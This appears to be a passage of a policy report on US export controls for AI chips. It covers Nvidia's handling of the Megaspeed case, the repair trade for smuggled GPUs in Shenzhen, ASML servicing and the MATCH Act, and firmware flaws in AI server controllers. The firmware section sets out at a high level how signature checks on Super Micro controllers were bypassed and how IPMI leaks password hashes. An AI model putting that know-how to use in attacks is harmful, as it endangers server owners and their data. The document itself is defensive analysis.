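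Huang's testimony is weaker evidence about why Nvidia stopped. Teter had made the decision about a year and a half before Huang testified under oath, and Huang said he had learned its circumstances only that week, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Commerce Department had also asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records shortly before the decision, and that request may have mattered as much as the boxes.

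### "No diversion"

The dates below come from the joint statement, the hearing and Nvidia's public comments.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens its investigation; Huang learns of government inquiries "sometime" that year |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US and Singaporean officials visit the company |
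| October 2025 | Nvidia says that it did its due diligence and found no evidence of illegal diversion |
| November 2025 | Huang tells Bloomberg that Nvidia has found "no diversion" of its chips to China |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang describes the boxes to the Senate |

Huang did not date the inspections, but if they led to the decision not to sell to Megaspeed, they must have begun by June 2025. When Nvidia made its reassuring statements that autumn, it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, apparently because Megaspeed would not let it finish its inspections.

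The statements could still be literally true, since Nvidia may well have found no diverted chips. But finding none means much less when the company being checked has limited the search, and Nvidia didn't mention those limits. Readers of the Bloomberg interview would have assumed that the checks had gone well.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. He replied that his statements were truthful and that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He also said he couldn't remember when he had learned of the no-sale decision, so he may not have known about it when he spoke to Bloomberg. That would answer the charge of lying, but it would also mean that Nvidia's main public spokesman on smuggling did not know about a crucial decision concerning its most suspect customer.

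At the hearing he conceded more than he had in 2025. He said that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, but he still knew of no evidence that Megaspeed had sent any.

### Who was in charge

Teter had testified a day before Huang's Senate appearance, in a nine-and-a-half-hour closed session with House members. No transcript is public, so the reports of contradictions come from lawmakers who were there, some of them strong critics of Nvidia.

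The clearest contradiction is over who was responsible for export compliance. According to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge, but that Teter had told lawmakers it "really wasn't him". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter contradicted Huang "in a number of places" but had known the answers to the committee's questions. John Moolenaar, another Republican, complained that Teter had been unclear about compliance.

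If Meeks's account is right, the man who made Nvidia's most important decision about Megaspeed did not consider himself responsible for the programme that decision was part of. Companies sometimes divide such work between lawyers and sales managers, but when a customer resists inspection, one person needs the authority to stop sales and to make sure the chief executive knows about the problem before he next gives an interview.

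Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

### Can a seller police its own sales?

In Nvidia's favour, it stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS restricted the company, even though Nvidia had money at stake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months and that the decision lay with Commerce. BIS had added no new names to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

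Nvidia may still have acted too late to make much difference. According to Crypto News Navigator, Megaspeed made most of its purchases within six weeks in one spring, presumably 2025, since so many of the chips were Blackwells. Nvidia's decision came in June. By then its chief executive had known about government inquiries for at least five months, and the warning signs in Megaspeed's ownership were even older.

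Nvidia could easily have afforded to lose the customer. Even if the whole $4.6 billion had come in one financial year, it would have been about 3.5% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2025. But a vendor bears the full cost of turning away an honest buyer, while most of the harm from selling to a dishonest one falls on the government whose controls have failed. A vendor will therefore tend to require more proof before stopping a sale than the government would want, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

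In his opening statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so, as quoted by Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). But under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller that sincerely does not believe a customer is diverting chips can still know enough to need a licence. No court or agency has found that Nvidia had such knowledge.

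Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, illustrates the limits of a supplier's checks. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted. Even if a supplier confirms where its chips are, that doesn't establish who is using them remotely.

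Another weakness of a vendor's private list is that it binds only the vendor. McGuire says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and he has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. Commerce's joint statement addressed neither point. If the ban applied only to Nvidia's own sales to a single company name, a server maker that didn't know about the ban could have innocently kept supplying the group. An Entity List designation is public and applies to every supplier, which is a strong reason to decide quickly whether to list a company once a vendor has reported a problem.

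### Customers' customers

Nvidia says smuggling happens several sales after its own, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as Huang put it. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. This is a fair description of the trade, and it fits the allegations in the Lui case.

It is less convincing as an account of Megaspeed. The company advertised itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and Nvidia knew it well enough to send people to inspect its deliveries. Company registers showed the history of its ownership, and reporters found the quiet office by visiting it. Mast said that Teter gave detailed accounts of many customers and their ties to the Chinese government, so Nvidia can evidently learn a good deal about buyers when it tries.

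Nvidia cannot easily see the agreements a customer makes with third parties. The Apex deposits were recorded in Megaspeed's internal files, and a customer has commercial reasons to keep such agreements from its supplier. Nvidia could have required Megaspeed to disclose, as a condition of sale, who was paying for the machines and who would use them. It would then have had to trust the answer or check it against something Megaspeed did not control.

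Electricity use is one possible check, as it was with Company-1's orders. By the same rough estimate of power per server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling. A vendor could compare that with the power the customer's data centres draw. A large shortfall would suggest that many of the chips were still in boxes or somewhere else, though the vendor could not tell which. Even if the power draw matched the estimate, that would not show who the tenants were.

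All these checks depend on the customer wanting more chips. Megaspeed let Nvidia's staff in while it was still buying, and Nvidia gave up its main leverage when it stopped selling to the company. The Entity List designation weakens the relationship further, because Megaspeed now needs a licence even for American spare parts. Nvidia is still investigating, but it has less to offer in exchange for inspecting the remaining boxes than it had in June 2025.

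## Repair shops in Shenzhen and chips without vendor support

Buyers of smuggled chips in China have never had a lawful way to get spare parts from Nvidia. In July 2025, after the Financial Times published its estimate of the smuggling trade, an Nvidia spokesperson called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". According to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story, the reason was that data centres need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorised products.

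Nvidia has hardly changed its position since. In March 2026, after the Super Micro indictment, it called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" (Tom's Hardware, *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*). In June, Jensen Huang told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled products were a dead end (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026).

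Nvidia withholds support for restricted products in China because US law forbids it to repair or replace them there. Nobody disputes this, but some dispute Nvidia's prediction that the hardware will therefore not meet its owners' needs. If the prediction were right, the US government could worry much less about where the chips go.

### The repair trade

By mid-2025 around a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, according to two of them, both in Shenzhen. Reuters interviewed the two for an investigation that BNN Bloomberg published in full as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The work is legal in China, though the owners asked Reuters not to name them. The two companies mostly repair H100s, but they also repair the older A100. The A100 had been on sale for more than two years before the United States banned its export to China,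 so a broken one in Shenzhen may have arrived lawfully.

The larger shop had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 the owners had set up a separate company for this work, and it was repairing up to 500 chips a month. Its test room has space for 256 servers and simulates a customer's data centre. With eight chips per server, a full room would hold 2,048 chips, the same number DeepSeek used to train V3. The smaller shop rented out GPUs until 2025 and says it can repair up to 200 chips a month.

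The shop owners supplied these figures, and they have a reason to overstate them because they advertise on social media. The figures also omit how many repairs fail and how many chips come back a month later. Still, a business growing this fast must have customers who think repaired chips are worth paying for.

### What an unsupported owner loses

Owners without vendor support lose the warranty. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU within the first three years, according to Reuters' sources. In Shenzhen, the owner pays 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair at the larger shop, or about a tenth of the chip's original price at the smaller one. Some lawful owners also have no warranty. Nvidia's terms for the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, limit the warranty to people who bought from its own store or an authorised reseller, and exclude anyone who buys the machine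 used. Its data-centre contracts may differ.

A repair shop can't make a new H100, so it needs genuine parts from donor boards. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware-review outlet, describes independent shops that salvage components from dead boards of banned GPUs. Some rebuild cards by hand with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. One man the reporters met thought it was no big deal to take a GPU off its board and "reball" it, which means replacing the grid of tiny solder balls that connects it to the board.

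Workshops can add memory to a gaming card by hand because the memory chips sit separately on the board. On an H100, the memory is stacked inside the same package as the processor. A workshop can replace a fan, a voltage regulator or a connector on an H100 board, but when a memory stack fails, it probably has to transfer a whole working package from another board. Those packages would have to come from boards that are broken in other ways, or from further smuggling. Gamers Nexus also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies.

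Diagnosis seems to be less of a problem. The shops offer software testing and can trace faults in circuit boards and memory. Nvidia offers basic diagnostic tools free to anyone. A technician who has seen several thousand broken H100s probably knows their common faults quite well.

Huang's argument is strongest on engineering help. When a job on a thousand chips runs slowly for no obvious reason, the fault may lie in the network, the cooling or the software, and Nvidia's engineers may have seen it before at another customer. A shop that repairs single boards can't help much with this. A leading Chinese AI company employs people who can diagnose such faults, but a university may not. Universities matter here because C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, lists direct acquisition by universities and research institutions as one of three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach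 Chinese users. Nvidia's newest systems are also harder to maintain because they link 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack. Reuters' reporting on the shops is mainly about older chips, so it doesn't establish that anyone in Shenzhen can repair such a rack.

### A cluster of 2,000 chips

How much this matters depends on how often chips fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training a large language model, describes failures in unusual detail. The data are dated, but they cover the H100, the chip that the shops mostly repair. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in the GPUs' main memory.

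(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

An owner of 2,000 chips could therefore expect about 180 faults a year, or one every two days. For an owner with no warranty, that sounds close to what Nvidia predicts.

But Meta was counting interruptions, not dead chips. In this kind of training, each chip does its share of a step and then waits for the others before the next step begins, so one chip that stops responding halts all of them. The chip often works again after a restart. If part of its memory has gone bad, the hardware can sometimes switch to spare rows. The same chip can also cause several interruptions and be counted each time. Meta's engineers restarted the job from a saved copy, usually automatically, and had to intervene heavily by hand only three times. The cluster spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. However, Meta had spare machines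 to swap in, which a smaller owner would have to buy in advance.

More recent evidence suggests higher rates for older chips. Industry sources told Reuters in 2025 that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. That implies that 20% to 50% of chips need repair each year, though people in the repair trade may overestimate how often chips break because they see only the broken ones. Some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years.

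The table shows the share of the 2,000 chips that would still work after three years if the owner bought no replacements. The calculation is based on the pessimistic assumption that every fault makes a chip unusable unless a shop can repair it.

| Faults per year | No repairs succeed | Half succeed | Nine in ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (Meta's rate) | 75% | 87% | 97% |
| 20% | 51% | 73% | 94% |
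| 50% | 13% | 42% | 86% |

At Meta's failure rate, the owner would still have 1,500 working chips after three years without any repairs, and newer models would by then have made those chips much less valuable. At the highest failure rate, the cluster would remain usable only if the shops could repair enough of the failed chips. Repair success rates in Shenzhen are therefore more important than the number of shops, but nobody has published them.

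Repairs are also cheap compared with the hardware. At about $280,000 per server, the price in the Lui purchase order, 2,000 H100s would cost $70 million. Repairing 180 of them a year at the larger shop's prices would cost between $250,000 and $510,000, which is under 1% of the purchase price. Even 1,000 repairs a year would cost at most $2.8 million.

Smugglers' markups seem to cost buyers far more than the loss of Nvidia's support does. By June 2026, according to The Next Web, the crackdown on smuggling had pushed the price of a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips to about $1 million in China, nearly double the US list price. Buyers who pay that much presumably know that Nvidia won't help them, but neither the higher price nor the lack of support has stopped them from buying.

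Some companies running chips without vendor support may be getting good results. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on "potentially smuggled" Blackwell chips. If the chips were obtained legally, Kimi K3 isn't evidence about unsupported hardware. Nobody outside these companies has measured how well a smuggled cluster runs. The available evidence suggests that withheld support is an extra cost that a determined buyer can afford, at least for the H100 generation.

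### Rebuilt boards and integrity

A chip that has overheated and been resoldered may occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, whereas a chip that fails outright stops the job and is noticed. Engineers call these unreported errors silent data corruption, and Meta blamed them for six interruptions of the Llama 3 training run, all on fully supported hardware. A wrong number during training may have no effect, or it may degrade the model without anyone tracing the problem to the chip. An owner can check for errors by running the same calculation on two chips and comparing the answers, but some faults appear only after days of heavy use, which may be why the larger shop wanted such a big test room.

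A technician who has a board for a week could also tamper with it by replacing the small memory chips that store firmware. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs check a cryptographic signature before they run their firmware, which should stop anyone from loading an altered version. Other processors in the server are not always as well protected. Anyone who sends in a whole server for repair may also be handing over disks that hold model weights.

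Salvage makes a GPU's history harder to investigate. If the board comes from one machine and the GPU from another, the owner can learn little about where the GPU has been from the board's serial number, or even from a clean sales record for the original server.

A Chinese lab might reasonably accept these risks, because it may have known its repairer for years and may trust him more than it trusts a foreign company bound by a hostile government's export rules. The risks are more worrying for someone who later buys the board without knowing it was rebuilt. This is a good argument for vendor-centred security, since an authorised service centre at least has records of which parts it replaced. Under the independence claim, documentation and outside auditors would provide the same assurance, but a buyer of salvaged boards from an anonymous shop has neither.

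### Lithography machines

Withdrawing service could do more damage in chip factories. ASML, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has never received one. Chinese chipmakers rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. One estimate, reported in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, is that they have at least 340 of these, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

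A lithography machine prints a chip layer by layer, and each layer must align with the one below to within a few nanometres. Chinese engineers print the same layer several times to draw finer lines than a DUV machine can print in one exposure, but every extra exposure is another chance of misalignment. Industry insiders say the yield (the share of usable chips on each wafer) is about 40% with this method, compared with the usual 80%.

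So poor calibration hurts these factories more than most. If a machine drifts and yield falls by ten percentage points, a factory at 80% yield loses an eighth of its output, while one at 40% loses a quarter. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology outlet IO+, reports that yields start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's service, but gives no source for the estimate. If the estimate is right, losing vendor service harms these factories much sooner than it would harm an owner of H100s at Meta's fault rate.

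Parts for DUV machines are also harder to find. Repairers can take parts from many thousands of dead GPUs, but the country has only a few hundred DUV machines, and their lenses and lasers are among the most difficult components in the industry to copy. There is also no cheap consumer version on which a technician could spend 15 years learning the trade.

ASML does employ people in China who know these machines, though. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, they would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. That might well keep a large share of the machines running, and a future competitor would learn how they work, but none of this would produce a new lens.

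### Dutch and US limits, and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to the best DUV models. The 2023 rules also cover software and technical knowledge for using those machines, so the Dutch government already controls part of their servicing. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, it took over the licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, from Washington in September 2024. The US rule of October 2022 restricts US citizens and residents from helping to service equipment at advanced Chinese chip factories, even equipment made elsewhere, but a Dutch engineer who is not a US citizen or resident can still do work that an American colleague would need a licence for.

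The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to end that difference. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, describes the bill's aim as aligning controls among allies and closing "servicing and entity-specific loopholes". ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US government had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, which helps explain why Congress took up the issue. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

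The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines servicing broadly, to include repair, calibration, remote troubleshooting, software and firmware updates, training, and passing on "industry best practices for maintenance". An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who advised a covered Chinese factory by telephone would need a licence, and the policy would be to refuse it.

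Allied governments would first get a chance to adopt equivalent rules. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over foreign machines with any American content. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) also suggests using General Prohibition 10, an existing export rule that bars people from dealing in or servicing an item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it.

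| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Factories under the servicing clause | Those that officials identify as making advanced chips | Chinese-owned factories making advanced chips, and all facilities of SMIC, Huawei and certain others |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The difference in coverage matters beyond AI because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Under the Senate version, a factory making these chips could lose ASML's service because of who owns it.

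The Dutch government objects mainly to the American claim of authority over a Dutch company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the government told Politico the US bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. ASML could also break one country's law by obeying another's, because under decrees China issued in 2026, a foreign company can face severe penalties for breaking a contract to follow another country's sanctions. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), estimates of the service revenue at stake usually range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but up to $9 billion of total Chinese sales could be at risk.

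Amuse on X objects that the bill would weaken the president's bargaining position by fixing in advance what an ally must concede and when. That's a fair point, though a deadline can also help a negotiator who wants to appear to have no choice. In early December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

### When withholding service works

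The effectiveness of refusing to service a machine depends largely on how quickly it deteriorates without maintenance. The refusal works only if the damage occurs before the owner can find or train someone else to do the work, and before the machine would have become obsolete anyway.

Withdrawing vendor support is a weak control on H100s because they fail slowly and repair shops can learn to fix them quickly. At Meta's fault rate, a cluster would lose at most a quarter of its chips in three years, and the larger Shenzhen shop went from its first AI chips to 500 repairs a month in less than a year. DUV machines deteriorate faster than H100s, if the estimate of 12 to 18 months is right, and they stay useful for much longer. Learning to service them without ASML would probably take years, though ASML's former staff could shorten that.

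Under either version of the MATCH Act, Chinese factories would have months to stock up on spare parts before any servicing ban began. If officials extended the deadline, they would have to report on how they are preventing stockpiling. But the text addresses stockpiles of chipmaking equipment and components, and a determined factory could buy many small wearing parts that no official has thought to list.

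The refusal must also cover every supplier who could step in. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as targets of the bill, alongside the Dutch company ASML. If only ASML withdrew, Chinese factories could turn to Japanese machines for some of their work, and Japan's government would have little reason to welcome restraint by its own companies. Nvidia's refusal has a similar gap, because Nvidia cannot stop repairers who have no obligations to it.

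A vendor that stops servicing a machine also stops learning about it, because engineers who visit a factory can see whether the machines are where they should be and get some idea of what the factory is making. After a total ban, ASML would be in roughly the same position as Nvidia with Megaspeed, with no visits to offer and no further threat to make. This is a reason to keep some service going at factories that make ordinary chips, under licences that officials can withdraw, and to refuse service completely only to factories that have already switched to advanced ones.

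In AI servers, firmware comes closest to meeting these conditions. A repairer can salvage a fan or a voltage regulator from a dead board, but he can't sign a new version of Nvidia's code. Attackers can start using a flaw on the day it becomes public.

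## Firmware updates for AI servers

A repairer in Shenzhen can still install a firmware update that the vendor has already signed, if he can get a copy. How much an owner loses without vendor support therefore depends partly on which updates are public and whether they work. Super Micro, for example, needed a year and three rounds of patches to fix one flaw in how its servers check new firmware.

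### The baseboard management controller

The flaw was in the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's main board with its own processor and operating system. The BMC keeps running when the main processor is off, so an administrator can remotely start the server, install an operating system or replace the firmware. A company with thousands of servers would struggle to manage them without it.

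An intruder who takes over the controller gets the same powers. He can switch the server off during a training run, reach its main operating system and the model weights stored there, and try to break into other machines. Security software on the server runs above the controller and doesn't detect what the controller does, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the intruder. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* quotes HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, as calling these controllers "effectively a sanctioned backdoor to whatever your real hardware is".

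The danger is greater at cloud companies that rent out whole servers, because different customers use the same machine in turn. If one customer alters the controller's firmware, the change could still be there when the next customer rents the server.

### How signed firmware works

Vendors sign firmware so that a controller can reject an altered copy. Super Micro keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and stores the matching public key in every controller. Before releasing an update, it computes a hash of the firmware, a short number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one bit. It then turns the hash into a signature. In RSA, the scheme Super Micro generally uses, the calculation (leaving out some padding) is

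signature = hashᵈ mod n

Here d is the private key, n is a very large public number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes what the controller does when an administrator uploads an update:

1. It reads the public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the new image (the file that contains the update).
2. It reads a table in the new image that lists the regions of the firmware, and computes a hash of the signed regions.
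3. It uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and installs the update if they match.

Step 3 checks whether signatureᵉ mod n = hash, where e is the other part of the public key. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a signature that passes without having d.

These steps protect the controller only during an update. Someone with physical access, such as a repair technician, could still write to the memory chip directly. A root of trust, usually a small piece of code and a key fixed in the hardware, defends against this. All later security checks depend on this component being correct. At start-up it checks the bootloader, the first program to run, and the bootloader should then check the operating system before starting it. If any stage fails to check the next, an altered program can run from that point on.

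A valid signature shows that the firmware came from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since, but the code may still have faults. The signature on an old version with a known vulnerability stays valid, so a controller needs a separate rule against going back to old versions.

### Three rounds of patches

In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed three flaws in its BMC firmware and credited Alexander Tereshkin of Nvidia's Offensive Security Research Team with finding them. The most instructive, CVE-2024-10237, let an attacker get altered firmware past the signature check.

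The cryptography was sound, but step 2 had a flaw. The table that lists what the controller should check is part of the image being checked, so whoever supplied the image could influence which parts the controller examined.

Supermicro's first fix restricted what the table could contain. Binarly, the firmware-security company where Ivanov works, found a way to bypass the fix, and this new flaw was designated CVE-2025-7937. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) attributes the flaw to the incomplete fix. Binarly also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in boards that use a different kind of table. Supermicro confirmed both flaws in September 2025 and rated each 7.2 out of 10 for severity.

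CVE-2025-6198 also exposed a gap in the root of trust. On the board Ivanov tested, the start-up check covered the bootloader but not the controller's operating system, so his altered version ran. He could also return the board to older firmware. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists a silicon root of trust and protection against such rollbacks as security features, but notes that some features may not apply to every product. A buyer could not have learned from that list how much of the start-up process the root of trust covered.

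Super Micro's second round of fixes also failed. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that on one board Super Micro had removed the checks from its first fix when it added new ones. Binarly bypassed the new checks on both kinds of board, and in January 2026 Super Micro released patches for the bypasses, tracked as CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

Ivanov examined the January patches and concluded that they work and block a return to the older versions. He had two reservations. Super Micro had not replaced its signing keys, which would have disabled the old versions more thoroughly. On one of the two boards he tested, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system rather than in the protected environment that held the earlier ones, so an attacker with full control of that system might bypass them.

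Super Micro reported no known malicious use in its advisories on all three rounds. This is only mildly reassuring, because altered controller firmware is so hard to detect. It is more reassuring that, to use any of these signature flaws, an attacker must either have administrator access to the controller or, as Binarly points out, trick an administrator into installing a malicious image. Such a trick is easier when the administrator gets firmware from an unofficial source.

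### One supplier's code in many brands

Some server makers buy their controller software instead of writing it. American Megatrends International (AMI) sells a package called MegaRAC, and Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, lists AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use it. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login over a network. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 because the attacker doesn't need an account.

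On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), to a catalogue of flaws under active attack (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives users until 16 July to apply the vendor's remedy or, if there is none, to stop using the product.

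AMI can't repair its customers' servers directly, so it sends corrected code to each server maker, which has to build the code into its own firmware, test it on its own boards and publish the result. The owner then has to install it. If a brand has gone out of business or stopped maintaining an old board, AMI's fix may never reach the owner. Buying from two brands doesn't necessarily help, since both may use AMI's code.

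Mistakes with keys can spread in the same way. In July 2024 Super Micro fixed a problem known as PKFAIL. The company had shipped some products with insecure keys that AMI had generated as a reference example. Those products relied on the keys as the root of trust for their BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor.

### Which AI servers needed the patches

Super Micro's long lists of affected boards include some used in AI servers. The company's *G2DMH-GI (For SuperServer Only)* describes a board that carries two of Nvidia's GH200 superchips, which combine a processor and a GPU. Its *X14DBG-LC+ ( For SuperServer Only )* describes a board that supports B200 chips, the type in some of the servers that prosecutors say went to China. The GH200 board needed all three rounds of patches and then another for a flaw published in June 2026.

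The table lists the flaws in the order of publication.

| Published | Flaw | Found by | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Super Micro signature check (CVE-2024-10237) | Nvidia | High |
| March 2025 | AMI login bypass (CVE-2024-54085) | Eclypsium | 10 |
| September 2025 | Super Micro signature check (CVE-2025-7937, CVE-2025-6198) | Binarly | 7.2 |
| January 2026 | Super Micro signature check (CVE-2025-12006, CVE-2025-12007) | Binarly | 7.2 |
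| June 2026 | Super Micro mail-service settings (CVE-2026-3820) | CoreWeave | 7.2 |
| July 2026 | Super Micro command-line service (CVE-2026-3821) | Eclypsium | 8.8 |

CoreWeave, an American cloud company that rents out AI chips, found the June flaw through its red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Supermicro warned that someone with administrator rights could use the flaw to compromise the controller permanently.

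The July flaw scores higher partly because anyone with an ordinary account on the controller can exploit it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3821* (2026) lists two affected boards. One of them supports Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Supermicro's *X14DBG-DAP (For SuperServer Only)*.

Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) was more worrying for cloud tenants. It covers flaws that AMD and outside auditors found in several components, including the feature of AMD's server processors that encrypts and isolates a tenant's memory so that the cloud company can't read it. A server using Nvidia's confidential computing needs a main processor with this kind of protection. A fix for such flaws goes from AMD to Supermicro and then to the cloud company, which has to install it. Unless the tenant can check the firmware version remotely, it has to rely on the cloud company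 to install the fix, even though the feature is supposed to protect the tenant from that company.

### Which updates anyone can download

Nvidia posts drivers for its data-centre GPUs on its public website, along with CUDA, the software developers use to program them. Super Micro also offers BMC firmware for its boards as a public download and does not require a support contract. Resellers send customers to Super Micro's site too. Thomas-Krenn, a German server company, tells customers in *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) to go to the manufacturer for versions that Thomas-Krenn has not yet tested and posted itself.

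Other updates are harder to get. Nvidia distributes firmware for its own DGX servers through a support portal for registered customers. Firmware for the GPU baseboards in other companies' servers usually comes through the server maker. Since 2014, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) has restricted some of its server firmware to customers with a warranty or support contract, although it kept updates for its management controllers free.

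So an unsupported machine does not have to stay unpatched. The owner of a diverted Super Micro server can probably update the GPU driver and the controller without contacting Super Micro or Nvidia. Unsupported owners are more likely to go without updates for GPU baseboards and DGX systems, but a customer with an account could pass the files to them. A server that checks signatures properly can confirm that an update is genuine, whoever supplied it. Super Micro's servers did not check signatures reliably until January 2026, and owners who got their firmware second-hand were the most exposed to tampered updates.

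An owner without vendor support loses the vendor's help when an update goes wrong. Supermicro warns that some boards need an intermediate firmware version installed before the January 2026 fixes, and refers questions to its technical support. The owner of a smuggled server has to try the update on one machine first or pay a repairer who has done it before, and may ruin a few boards while learning.

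Vendors could try to make firmware a stronger control by ending public downloads, but copies would still circulate unless the vendor tied each update to a particular machine's serial number. This restriction might work against smugglers, but it would shut out honest buyers of used servers, whose unpatched machines would endanger everyone connected to them. It would also let the vendor or its government decide which servers stay secure, and foreign buyers would probably object to that almost as strongly as to a kill switch.

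### Weaknesses that remain after an update

Full vendor support doesn't guarantee a secure controller either. In May 2026 Lava, an Israeli security company, found 36,872 controllers reachable from the public internet through IPMI, the standard protocol for managing servers remotely. About two-thirds of them gave out data derived from a password before login, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). An attacker can use that data to test password guesses on their own computers, without the server's owner noticing. Lava judged that about a third of the passwords were weak enough to recover.

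No patch exists for the leak of IPMI password hashes, because it comes from the 2004 version of the protocol. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that the affected machines included modern Super Micro and HPE servers at GPU providers, some still using their factory passwords.

Lava tested two servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines and permits such tests. It recovered both passwords and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure. Both servers used the X13DEM board, which is on Super Micro's lists for all three rounds of signature patches. Nobody has published whether the company had installed those patches. If it hadn't, the need for administrator access, which kept the severity score down, would have offered little protection.

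Owners with vendor support are also exposed to the newest flaws. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in controllers from eight vendors, most of them still without patches. Network World reports that with these flaws, an intruder could enter roughly a third of controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, up from about 12%. The figure for internal networks comes from runZero's customers, who may not be typical.

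The best protection against these attacks is to put the controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach, which requires no help from the vendor. An unsupported cluster in Shenzhen with an isolated management network could well be safer from outside attack than a fully supported one in Texas whose controllers can be reached from the internet.

### Independent review and open firmware

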